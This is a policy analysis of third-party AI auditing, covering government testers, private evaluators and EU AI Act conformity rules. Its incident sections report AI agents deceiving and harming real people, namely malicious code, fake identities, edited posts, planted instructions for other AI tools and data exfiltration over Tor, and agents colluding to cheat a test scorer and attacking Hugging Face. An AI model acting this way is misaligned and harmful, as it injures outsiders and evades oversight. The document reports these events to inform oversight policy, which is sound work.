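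The test could not settle whether OpenAI should have released GPT-6.2 Astra, because that depended on whether the safeguards were good enough, and AISI had tested the model without them. The test's value to the public was also limited because AISI published its findings on December 1, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model to customers.

### The July 2026 incident

Four months before the Zero Energy test, AISI lost control of another test. It was comparing an old simulated network with a new one and tested seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. Each model worked as an agent, taking many steps without supervision to find a protected piece of data. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and connected the agents to the open internet so that they could download tools.

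According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations between July 25 and 28. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent files, some of them harmful, directly to people, and tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. It left messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left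 behind.

On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the agents had started three days earlier and nobody had been watching them live.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it. It accepted part of the blame because it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed, but this cannot fully explain what happened, because agents with correct instructions sometimes behaved the same way.

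Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October on the same day as AISI's own follow-up, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and did not blame the tester. It counted nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 had gone beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. Järviniemi and colleagues, who investigated for AISI, found similar behaviour in other companies' models when they recreated the situation.

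Outside experts differed in their views of AISI's conduct. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don’t test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of the private evaluator Apollo Research called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but agreed that AISI should have had dedicated monitoring from the start.

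Private testers have had similar accidents. In July Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later traced four incidents to tests built by one outside partner. The partner had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

AISI has since tightened its rules. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, and AISI is introducing live monitoring that can block an agent's actions. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. AISI planned to have METR, a nonprofit evaluator, review the incident independently.

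These changes are sensible, but AISI wrote the new rules and approached the reviewer itself. This is self-regulation, and it has the same weaknesses as self-regulation by a company. A law that requires dangerous tests should therefore also set minimum rules for the testers, including containment, live monitoring and a duty to report accidents. Otherwise, requiring more tests could lead to more accidents like this one.

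### For and against public testers

The need for secrecy is probably the best reason to have the government do some of the testing. A good test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain information that would help someone build one, and government staff can hold security clearances. They can also draw on expertise that a private auditor would find hard to get, such as the National Cyber Security Centre's review of Zero Energy.

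A public tester does not depend on fees from the company it tests. It also has a mandate to consider people who never use an AI system but might be harmed by it.

However, AISI relies on invitations, so a developer it embarrassed could give it less time with the next model, or none. So far there is little sign of this. AISI reported the Mythos 5 incident in August, and Anthropic still gave it a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. OpenAI also let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra after it had reported GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the same incident. But outsiders can't tell whether AISI softened a report to stay on good terms with a company, a temptation that a legal right of access would remove.

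Political direction is harder to guard against. The American centre was renamed twice in about 16 months, and its staff now report informally to the White House. A government that wants its country to lead in AI may not welcome bad news about its most successful companies. A private tester would have clients to please, but an election would not change its mission.

Public bodies also struggle to recruit. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, drawn by pay that universities and most governments can't match. In nuclear power, INPO matched industry salaries, but the utilities funded it. Speed matters too. AISI and its partners spent five months on Zero Energy, and the first models to solve it did so for a few hundred dollars a run.

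### Lessons from nine other testing regimes

*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), compares who conducts audits in nine regimes. Eight are American, including those for aviation, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, and the ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms. The paper divides an audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it, because a different body can do each part.

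Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where mistakes could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, checking was expensive, or the information was sensitive. They also did more in industries dominated by a few companies, where there were fewer audits to do. For radio devices, by contrast, private auditors collect and judge the evidence and the government oversees the auditors, because there are too many devices for officials to test each one and the potential harm is fairly small.

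For AI, this pattern suggests dividing the work between public bodies and private auditors. Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies take a direct part in the tests most relevant to national security, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors could check a company's management and most of its security, and run standard tests through the ordinary customer interface, under public supervision. The government could also appoint outside experts for the sensitive tests, which would help with recruitment without letting the company choose its tester.

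Public testers would need far more staff for this. The paper counts about 1,200 people working on audits of medical devices and 1,800 on aviation at American agencies, and concludes that a country like the United States would need hundreds for AI. The estimate is very rough and depends heavily on how the paper adjusts for industry size. It scales each agency's staff to an AI industry worth $25 billion a year, which turns 40 people working on nuclear cybersecurity into between 1,250 and 2,000. AI revenue has also grown a great deal since 2024. Even the low end of the estimate would be a large increase for a centre that the Associated Press calls tiny.

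The paper describes how these regimes divide the work but does not measure which division produces better audits. It rates public involvement in aviation as high at every step, even though the FAA left most certification work to the manufacturers despite having engineers of its own.

Stein and colleagues also found that in aviation, medicine and nuclear cybersecurity, what public bodies learned from access to companies' information allowed them to write more standard guidelines and, over time, hand some audits to private firms. That is a good argument for governments to do the hardest AI tests themselves at first, while the methods are still unsettled. They should then hand over tests one at a time, since the FAA's worst mistake with the 737 MAX was to delegate the safety analysis of new software.

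## Private evaluators working inside AI companies

Like government institutes, a few private groups test AI models before release. In 2026, some of these groups' staff worked in AI companies' offices for days or months, reading records that customers could not see. The companies had invited them and usually had a say in what they could investigate and publish.

### METR, Apollo Research and AVERI

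METR is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release and reviews Anthropic's reports on its own risks. In October 2026 METR published a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents. The review found several new vulnerabilities.

Donations pay for most of METR's work. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free computing credits from the companies it evaluates. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, roughly seven times the maximum Congress allowed the US government's testing institute for 2024.

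Apollo Research specialises in testing AI models for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose. Apollo Research (2026) pointed to growing market demand for its tests. It later announced a pilot in which six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months.

Apollo Research is also building a tool for monitoring AI agents, which the companies it evaluates might want to buy. This creates the same sort of conflict of interest that consulting created for Enron's auditor. Apollo has put a separate team in charge of the product, which reduces the conflict, but both teams still belong to the same business.

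Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he writes that it tries to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI company employees who, Brundage says, "know where the bodies are buried". METR has to refuse donations from staff at frontier AI companies.

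### What evaluators agree to

The public learned very little from early private testing. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR should not be credited with having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and lacked enough access for a proper evaluation.

Evaluators can now publish more, but often only with permission. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Evaluators sign a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish to protect secrets and check facts. OpenAI offers all evaluators payment or free credits that never depend on the results, and some evaluators decline them.

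Under the excerpted terms, an unreleased model's outputs are confidential, and so is any work an evaluator produces by using the model. An evaluator who finds a serious problem before release may therefore need OpenAI's written approval to warn the public. In one excerpt, the terms of the agreement are confidential too, so outsiders can't easily compare different evaluators' terms.

Evaluators can refuse terms like these. The research organisation FAR.AI says in *We are committed to transparency* that it has turned down contracts restricting its right to publish. It may hold back a finding to prevent harm, such as an attacker exploiting an unfixed flaw, but not to protect a company from competitive damage.

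### The Hugging Face investigation

In early July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to break into software using a specified flaw. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but found a way to leave messages in a shared software store, and about 1,200 used the messages to work out how to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

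OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned repairs were adequate.

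OpenAI also set the dates, June 26 to July 13, which left out important events before and after. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13.

The investigators first spent two days at OpenAI, working from about 285 transcripts that the company had selected by searching for signs of the attack. They pointed out gaps in the evidence, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files from the board. They had also spoken to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

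To check whether the transcripts were complete, the evaluators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. This is a clever test that other evaluators could copy. But the messages and transcripts both came from OpenAI, so the test could not reveal anything missing from both.

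The evaluators had no access to the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

### What $400,000 of free credits bought

The investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts themselves in six days because many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so they had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item posted by the California State Senate, mentioned that figure alongside a bill that would have the state officially recognise independent evaluators.

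METR's reliance on OpenAI for help it could not buy is probably a greater threat to its independence than the money. METR did not profit from the credits, and with $71 million in commitments it could have paid such a bill occasionally. But OpenAI also gave the investigators a tenfold higher limit on how fast they could process text, and it removed cybersecurity filters that had been getting in the way of their work. If OpenAI had refused either request, the report would have been much thinner.

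A bigger concern is that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the attacking agents were running on. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking description. The Sol agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues never caught Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

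A model from another developer would have been a better choice for at least a sample of the transcripts. OpenAI would probably not have wanted its models' raw reasoning on a rival's servers, but an open-weight model could have run on OpenAI's own computers. That model might have been worse at the analysis, but the investigators could have used disagreements between the two models to choose which passages to read themselves.

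OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, and cut some context about how the main research model was trained. In return, the investigators could describe the terms of their work and say whether any important cuts remained unexplained, and they reported none. This helps because readers at least know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns.

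The investigators also admitted that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. This worry affected their judgement calls when drafting and redacting, though they stood by their conclusions. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and called for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American plane crashes.

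In OpenAI's favour, it let outsiders in while its own inquiry was still running, and it filled the gaps they complained about. Parts of the published report are also embarrassing to the company. But the report can't show how a less cooperative company would have behaved, since that company could have decided not to invite anyone.

### What each kind of access can show

Apollo Research argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. The incident supports at least part of this argument, since an unreleased research model did most of the damage and tests of public products would not have included it.

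| Access | What an evaluator can do | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer account | Send requests and read the answers | How the public product behaves now. A dangerous answer reveals a problem, but safe answers prove little |
| Special access to several versions | Switch off filters and read the model's reasoning | What the model could do if its safeguards failed, and whether it seems to be holding back |
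| Model internals | Examine internal activity or retrain the model | Whether it has abilities or tendencies that ordinary tests miss |
| Staff and records | Interview employees, read decision logs and incident reports, check how the company used its computers | Whether the company ran the tests it describes and followed its own rules |

An evaluator can have one of the deeper kinds of access without the others. An evaluator with complete access to a model's weights still can't tell whether managers ignored a warning. Company emails might show that, but an evaluator could read all of them and still learn little about what the model can do.

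Evaluators who work inside a company for months may also start to think like the staff around them, a risk that short tests avoid. Apollo's staff are better placed than Boeing's authorized representatives because OpenAI does not employ them, but they still need a clear duty to report what they see.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues, a group of nearly 50 people, proposed a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) depend on the length of the audit, the depth of access and how much the auditor still accepts without checking.

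| Level | Length | Rough cost | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Most of what the company says |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | $1 million or more | That the parts examined are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
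| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | That nobody has found a way to cheat that the designers did not foresee |

AAL-1 was the best existing practice when the paper came out, and the group recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, which it thought could be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in standard methods and ways of protecting secrets. AAL-3 and AAL-4, the two highest levels, were not yet feasible. The group guessed that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with heavy investment.

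The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain, and the Hugging Face investigation suggests that some may be too low. The investigation's credits alone, for six days of work on seven questions, cost about as much as the paper's estimate for a whole AAL-1 audit.

Suppose a developer claims that it never runs a model capable of serious cyberattacks without the safeguards in its safety framework, even internally.

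At AAL-1, the auditor spends three weeks testing the developer's main product. The auditor finds that the model is dangerous with its filters off, but that the filters block the attacks the auditor tries. The auditor can report that this product's safeguards withstood these tests, but must rely on the developer's claims about every other model.

An AAL-2 auditor also repeats some of the developer's own tests, reads release records, interviews staff and checks that customers are getting the version being audited. This work could reveal that a team skipped a safeguard to meet a deadline, but it would probably miss a research model that nobody mentioned.

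By AAL-3, the auditor has a continuous view of all major training runs and tracks how the developer uses its computing power. If a large share of the chips had spent two months on work missing from the records, the auditor would ask what it was. Someone other than the developer must pay the auditor, for instance through a pooled fund.

AAL-4 is for a developer that might tamper with the monitoring itself. Several separate teams would check the chips, inspect buildings at short notice and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The paper's intended uses include verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where neither government would trust a company's own claims.

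If auditors stated the level, buyers and legislators could tell a three-week test from a permanent presence.

### OpenAI's advice on reporting a test

Evaluators with good access can still run a poor test. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to state exactly which claim a test supports. Estimating the most a model can do, measuring how well safeguards resist attack, and comparing models under equal conditions each require a different setup.

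A model's test score depends heavily on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and chances to retry. The time and computing power allowed also matter. When Britain's AI Security Institute raised the computing budget tenfold in one hacking test, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI says a score like this should count only as a lower bound on what the model can do.

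The guidance also asks evaluators to check for things that distort results. A model may refuse the task, already know the answers, deliberately do badly or cheat. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the figure fell to about six hours once METR discounted successes that came from cheating.

OpenAI also lists unsolvable tasks as a hazard, because they make a model look less able than it is. Two months later, the impossible tasks in ExploitGym had a much worse effect: they gave agents a reason to look for ways to cheat. Evaluators therefore also have a safety reason to check that their tasks can be solved.

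This is good technical advice, and an evaluator that followed it would write a more honest report. But it comes from a company that evaluators test. It covers how to run a test, but not who chooses the questions or approves publication. OpenAI also says it does not try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, the subject of the Hugging Face investigation.

### The risk to secrets and security

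METR has had two close calls of the kind that makes AI companies wary of giving outsiders access. METR (2026) reports that in March a researcher put an AI-written app online with a flaw that silently turned off its login check. An attacker asked an AI agent running there for its access key, got it, and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. METR got the credits for free, so no bill or spending limit alerted it to the theft.

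In May, hackers who may have been after frontier models probed METR's public systems. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database that included some sensitive model data. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes no sensitive information got out in either incident. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and added spending alerts.

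METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes fairly strict rules. Staff refer to each unreleased model by a codename such as "playful-panda", and only those evaluating it can see its answers. When staff comment publicly on a company, they may rely only on public information.

Besides on-site work, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving auditors monitored devices. For the most sensitive material, they point to the "clean teams" used in company mergers, whose members see a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where those secrets would give an advantage. A sealed computing environment could let auditors test a model without being able to copy it, and keep the company from seeing the tests. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried a version of this, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

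Evaluators can also endanger people outside the company. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testers had reported its models exceeding the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests.

These risks justify strict conditions on access, but they are a weak reason to keep evaluators out entirely. Companies have security failures too, as OpenAI did in July, and an outsider who finds one early may prevent a worse leak. Most of the safeguards evaluators would need are fairly ordinary, and a company could require them before granting access.

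### Legal protection

Testing a model's safeguards means trying to get around them, which a company's terms of service may forbid. If an evaluator does this without an invitation, the company could close their account or sue, and some tests might break hacking laws. Researchers who expect their findings to embarrass the company have good reason to worry about these risks.

Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors", rules that would protect people who test in good faith and follow established practices. They want this protection to be narrow enough that victims of a careless test can still claim compensation. That limit seems right given the British institute's accident in July, because complete immunity would give testers less reason to monitor their agents.

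### Insurers and buyers

Companies might invite auditors even without a law if insurers or customers insisted. The best-known precedent is Underwriters Laboratories (UL). The electrical engineer William Henry Merrill founded it in Chicago in 1894 with support from fire insurers, who were worried about fires caused by electrical equipment.

The insurers had reason to want honest tests because they paid for the fires, whereas a New York garage has an incentive to pass a dirty car. UL later benefited from American workplace rules too, which require many electrical products to have approval from a recognised laboratory.

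An AI insurer could work in a similar way. Suppose a developer buys $500 million of cover at a premium of 2%, or $10 million a year. If the insurer lowers the premium to 1.5% after a $1 million audit, the developer saves $2.5 million, or $1.5 million after paying for the audit. The insurer would probably want to approve the auditor, since a lenient one could cost it far more than the audit fee.

Fire insurers, however, could learn from thousands of fires, while the worst AI risks are new and have no such record. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether. These insurers have no reason to ask for an audit of the risks they exclude. The group wants governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions, and to require AI developers that sell to the government to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

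An insurance premium is also a poor measure of harm beyond the policy's limit. If a model helped someone cause $100 billion of damage, the insurer in the example would pay at most $500 million, so the premium would reflect only a small part of the danger. The group behind these proposals includes two people from the AI Underwriting Company and one from UL Solutions, businesses that could gain if the idea were widely adopted.

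Large buyers can demand audits. A bank might refuse to use a model until an outsider has checked how the developer protects customer data, but protecting people who never use the model is more a government's concern. Brundage and colleagues want audit requirements in public contracts, with the strictest ones for health and defence. A developer could still avoid these requirements by not selling to the government.

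## European Union rules: self-assessment, certifiers and platform audits

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for others that it classes as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, the company that makes the system checks it and declares that it complies, with no outside assessment required.

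Two other sets of European rules rely more on outside checks. A code of practice commits developers of the most capable general-purpose models to bring in independent evaluators, and the Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms pay for a yearly audit.

### How the Act decides who checks

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration, and courts and elections. A system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the older EU law on that product provides for third-party assessment.

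The company that makes a system on the list, which the Act calls the provider, makes the first decision and may conclude that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow clerical task. The European Commission wanted to drop the duty to register such systems in an EU database, but lawmakers kept it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

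For a system that is high-risk, much depends on harmonised standards. These are technical standards that the Commission has requested from Europe's standards bodies and listed in the EU's Official Journal. The law presumes that a company following one meets the corresponding legal requirement. The European Commission's *Article 43* gives the rules on who assesses the system, and a provider can work through them in this order:

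1. Does one of the older product laws cover the system? If so, the provider follows that law's procedure, and the AI Act's requirements become part of the assessment.
2. If not, is it a biometric system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd or reads people's emotions? The provider may check it alone only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications issued by the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body.
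3. Does it belong to one of the other seven areas? The provider checks it alone, whether or not it has followed any standard.

A public regulator takes the notified body's place for biometric systems meant for the police or for immigration and asylum authorities. Any high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

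The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lists the fields in which a notified body can be designated under the Act. Biometrics is the only one of the Act's eight high-risk areas on that list. Under the regulation, a manufacturer need not choose an outside assessment merely because its product contains high-risk AI.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough certifiers.

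### A hiring tool and a medical scanner

Suppose a small company sells software that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. Employment is on the list, so the company has to check its training data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and test the software's accuracy. It then carries out what the Act calls internal control and "declares on its sole responsibility" that the software complies (Annex VI, as reproduced in INNOQ's *Conformity Assessment Procedure*). The company puts a CE mark on the software, registers it and starts selling it without any outside testing.

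Self-assessment resembles the American system for cars, in which carmakers certify their own vehicles and regulators can later demand records and impose fines. But faults in hiring software are harder to notice than a stalling car, because a rejected applicant usually doesn't know how the software ranked anyone else. A regulator that relies on complaints about hiring tools may therefore wait a long time to receive any.

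Suppose another company sells software that marks possible tumours on medical scans. EU medical device law generally requires a notified body to assess diagnostic software. Under the AI Act, that body would also examine things such as data quality, human oversight and the company's quality management system (its written procedures). The company still chooses and pays the notified body, as PIP did for its breast implants.

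The manufacturer of a regulated product does not always need a certifier, though. The law on toys, for example, lets a manufacturer assess its own toys if it follows harmonised standards for all the relevant requirements. If a toy contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer must also follow standards or specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for such systems to qualify for self-assessment.

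The 2026 amendments partly separate certifiers from the companies they assess when a high-risk system is built by the same company as its underlying general-purpose model, or is built into a very large online platform. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and entrusts a notified body to carry it out on its behalf. The company pays the notified body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the assignment immediately if the work is inadequate.

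This arrangement is better than the one in Gujarat before the experiment, because the certifier has to satisfy the Commission as well as the company that pays it. However, it will apply to few systems, because only biometric systems and AI in regulated products need a certifier, and the rule for model developers excludes regulated products. It might cover, for example, an OpenAI tool that read callers' emotions from their voices.

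### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

None of these assessments is compulsory yet, because the EU postponed the rules on high-risk systems days before they were due to start applying in August 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of companies that make general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| December 2, 2027 | Requirements for the uses listed in Annex III, originally due in August 2026 |
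| August 2, 2028 | Requirements for AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |
| August 2, 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Apart from those public-sector systems, a high-risk system already on the market by its deadline is exempt from the requirements until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so if the hiring company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling that version for years without an assessment. This spares companies from redoing old products, but it also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid improvements that would count as a significant change.

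The amendments also took machinery out of the Act's ordinary procedures. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the separate law on machines, and these must apply by August 2028.

### Missing standards and scarce certifiers

Lawmakers justified the delay mainly by the lack of standards. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By late October 2026 they had produced one harmonised standard, and the rest were still in development.

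That standard, EN 18286, took effect on October 14, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system and is not specific to any sector (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). A company could therefore follow it and still sell a hiring tool that ranks applicants badly, much as chemical companies could follow the Responsible Care codes without cutting pollution.

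Finishing the missing standards will reduce the amount of outside assessment that the Act requires for biometric systems. A company that makes face-recognition software can't yet claim to have applied standards for accuracy or data quality, because none has official status. If the rules applied today, it would have to hire a certifier, but once the standards have official status, it will be able to check itself.

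CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the final vote if national members and stakeholders respond positively. CEN and CENELEC then address any comments in the next version. Companies get the standard sooner, but a flaw raised in the comments could stay in force until the revision.

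In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). The request matters because Parliament debates the law in public, but technical committees write the standards that can settle what its vague phrases require in practice.

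The approval of certifiers is also running late. Member states must first name the authorities that will approve them, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that most were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline. Team-NB, which represents notified bodies for medical devices, warned that the formal procedure for approving its members under the AI Act might not begin until early 2027. Its *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* says this would leave less than two years to approve the certifiers and assess the devices. Team-NB's members would rather avoid a second approval, but the worry is reasonable because a shortage of certifiers forced the EU to postpone its medical device deadlines in 2023.

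The amendments partly solve this problem. Certifiers approved under the older product laws can also assess AI if their earlier approval examined certain matters, such as independence and competence. They have until January 28, 2028 to apply for approval under the AI Act. But the explanatory part of the regulation describes the power to assess AI as lasting 18 months from July 2026. If taken literally, this means the power would expire about six months before the rules for medical devices take effect.

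### What an assessment costs

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system. Checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The estimate assumed a system worth about €170,000, so the total is between 5% and 9% of the system's value. The estimate excluded work that a careful company would do anyway.

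A more recent figure is nearly three times as high, at €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes this estimate to the Commission. The estimate covers the extra cost of compliance in general, not a certifier's fee specifically.

Both figures are costs per system, but some of the biggest costs are per company, so the figures can mislead a small company. The study behind the 2021 estimate put the cost of building a quality management system from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. If building one costs €200,000, a company with 50 high-risk products spends €4,000 per product, while the small hiring company has to recover all €200,000 from its only product.

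The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used numbers like these in 2021 to argue that a small business with one high-risk system could have to pay up to €400,000. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study replied that many companies already have a quality management system and would only need to adapt it. That is probably true of a medical device maker, which the law already requires to have one, but less likely of a start-up selling hiring software.

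The hiring company has to build a quality system even though no certifier will ever visit, so the system's high cost is not an argument against outside assessment. In the 2021 estimate, checking made up between a third and a half of the cost per AI system, and the company pays for some of that checking even when it does the work itself. The 2026 amendments therefore aim to reduce paperwork by giving smaller companies a simplified form for their technical documentation, which certifiers must accept, and by letting many of them simplify parts of the quality system.

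### Outside evaluators for general-purpose models

The rules described so far concern AI systems with a particular use. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but the Act itself does not require an outsider to take part.

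That commitment comes from a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) concerns only models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises its provisions on outside evaluators. Companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess each such model, with two exceptions:

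- The model is comparably safe to one whose safety has already been shown.
- The company can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

The first exception spares companies from repeating an expensive evaluation after every small improvement, but it also lets the company make the initial judgement that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one. A company that misjudged a new ability could skip the test that would have revealed it. The second exception deals with a real shortage of evaluators, but a developer might drive evaluators away by offering too little time or demanding control over publication. The code would be stronger if it required companies using this exception to publish the terms they had offered.

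The code asks for more access than most voluntary testing has involved. Its examples include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) object in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. They report that evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. An evaluator who wants two months and gets two weeks would find it hard to prove that the company had broken the code.

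Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they meet the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code also lacks the legal force of a harmonised standard. The European Parliament notes that only harmonised standards create a presumption of compliance, and that the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026.

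The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall, whether or not the developer has signed the code. Neither the British nor the American testing institute has such powers. The code gives evaluators no power to block a release. They inform the company's decision, which the Commission can challenge afterwards.

### The dispute over making outside tests mandatory

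Under the first draft of the code, from November 2024, companies would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by the Commission's AI Office and suitable third parties (The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*). This became perhaps the most disputed measure in the code.

Industry submissions proposed that the drafters encourage outside assessment only if a model posed risks beyond those of existing models, its developer lacked the expertise to assess those risks, and a qualified assessor was available. A large developer with a good internal team could therefore have avoided outside assessment however dangerous its new model was. The proposal treats outside testers only as a source of missing expertise and does not account for the internal team's conflict of interest.

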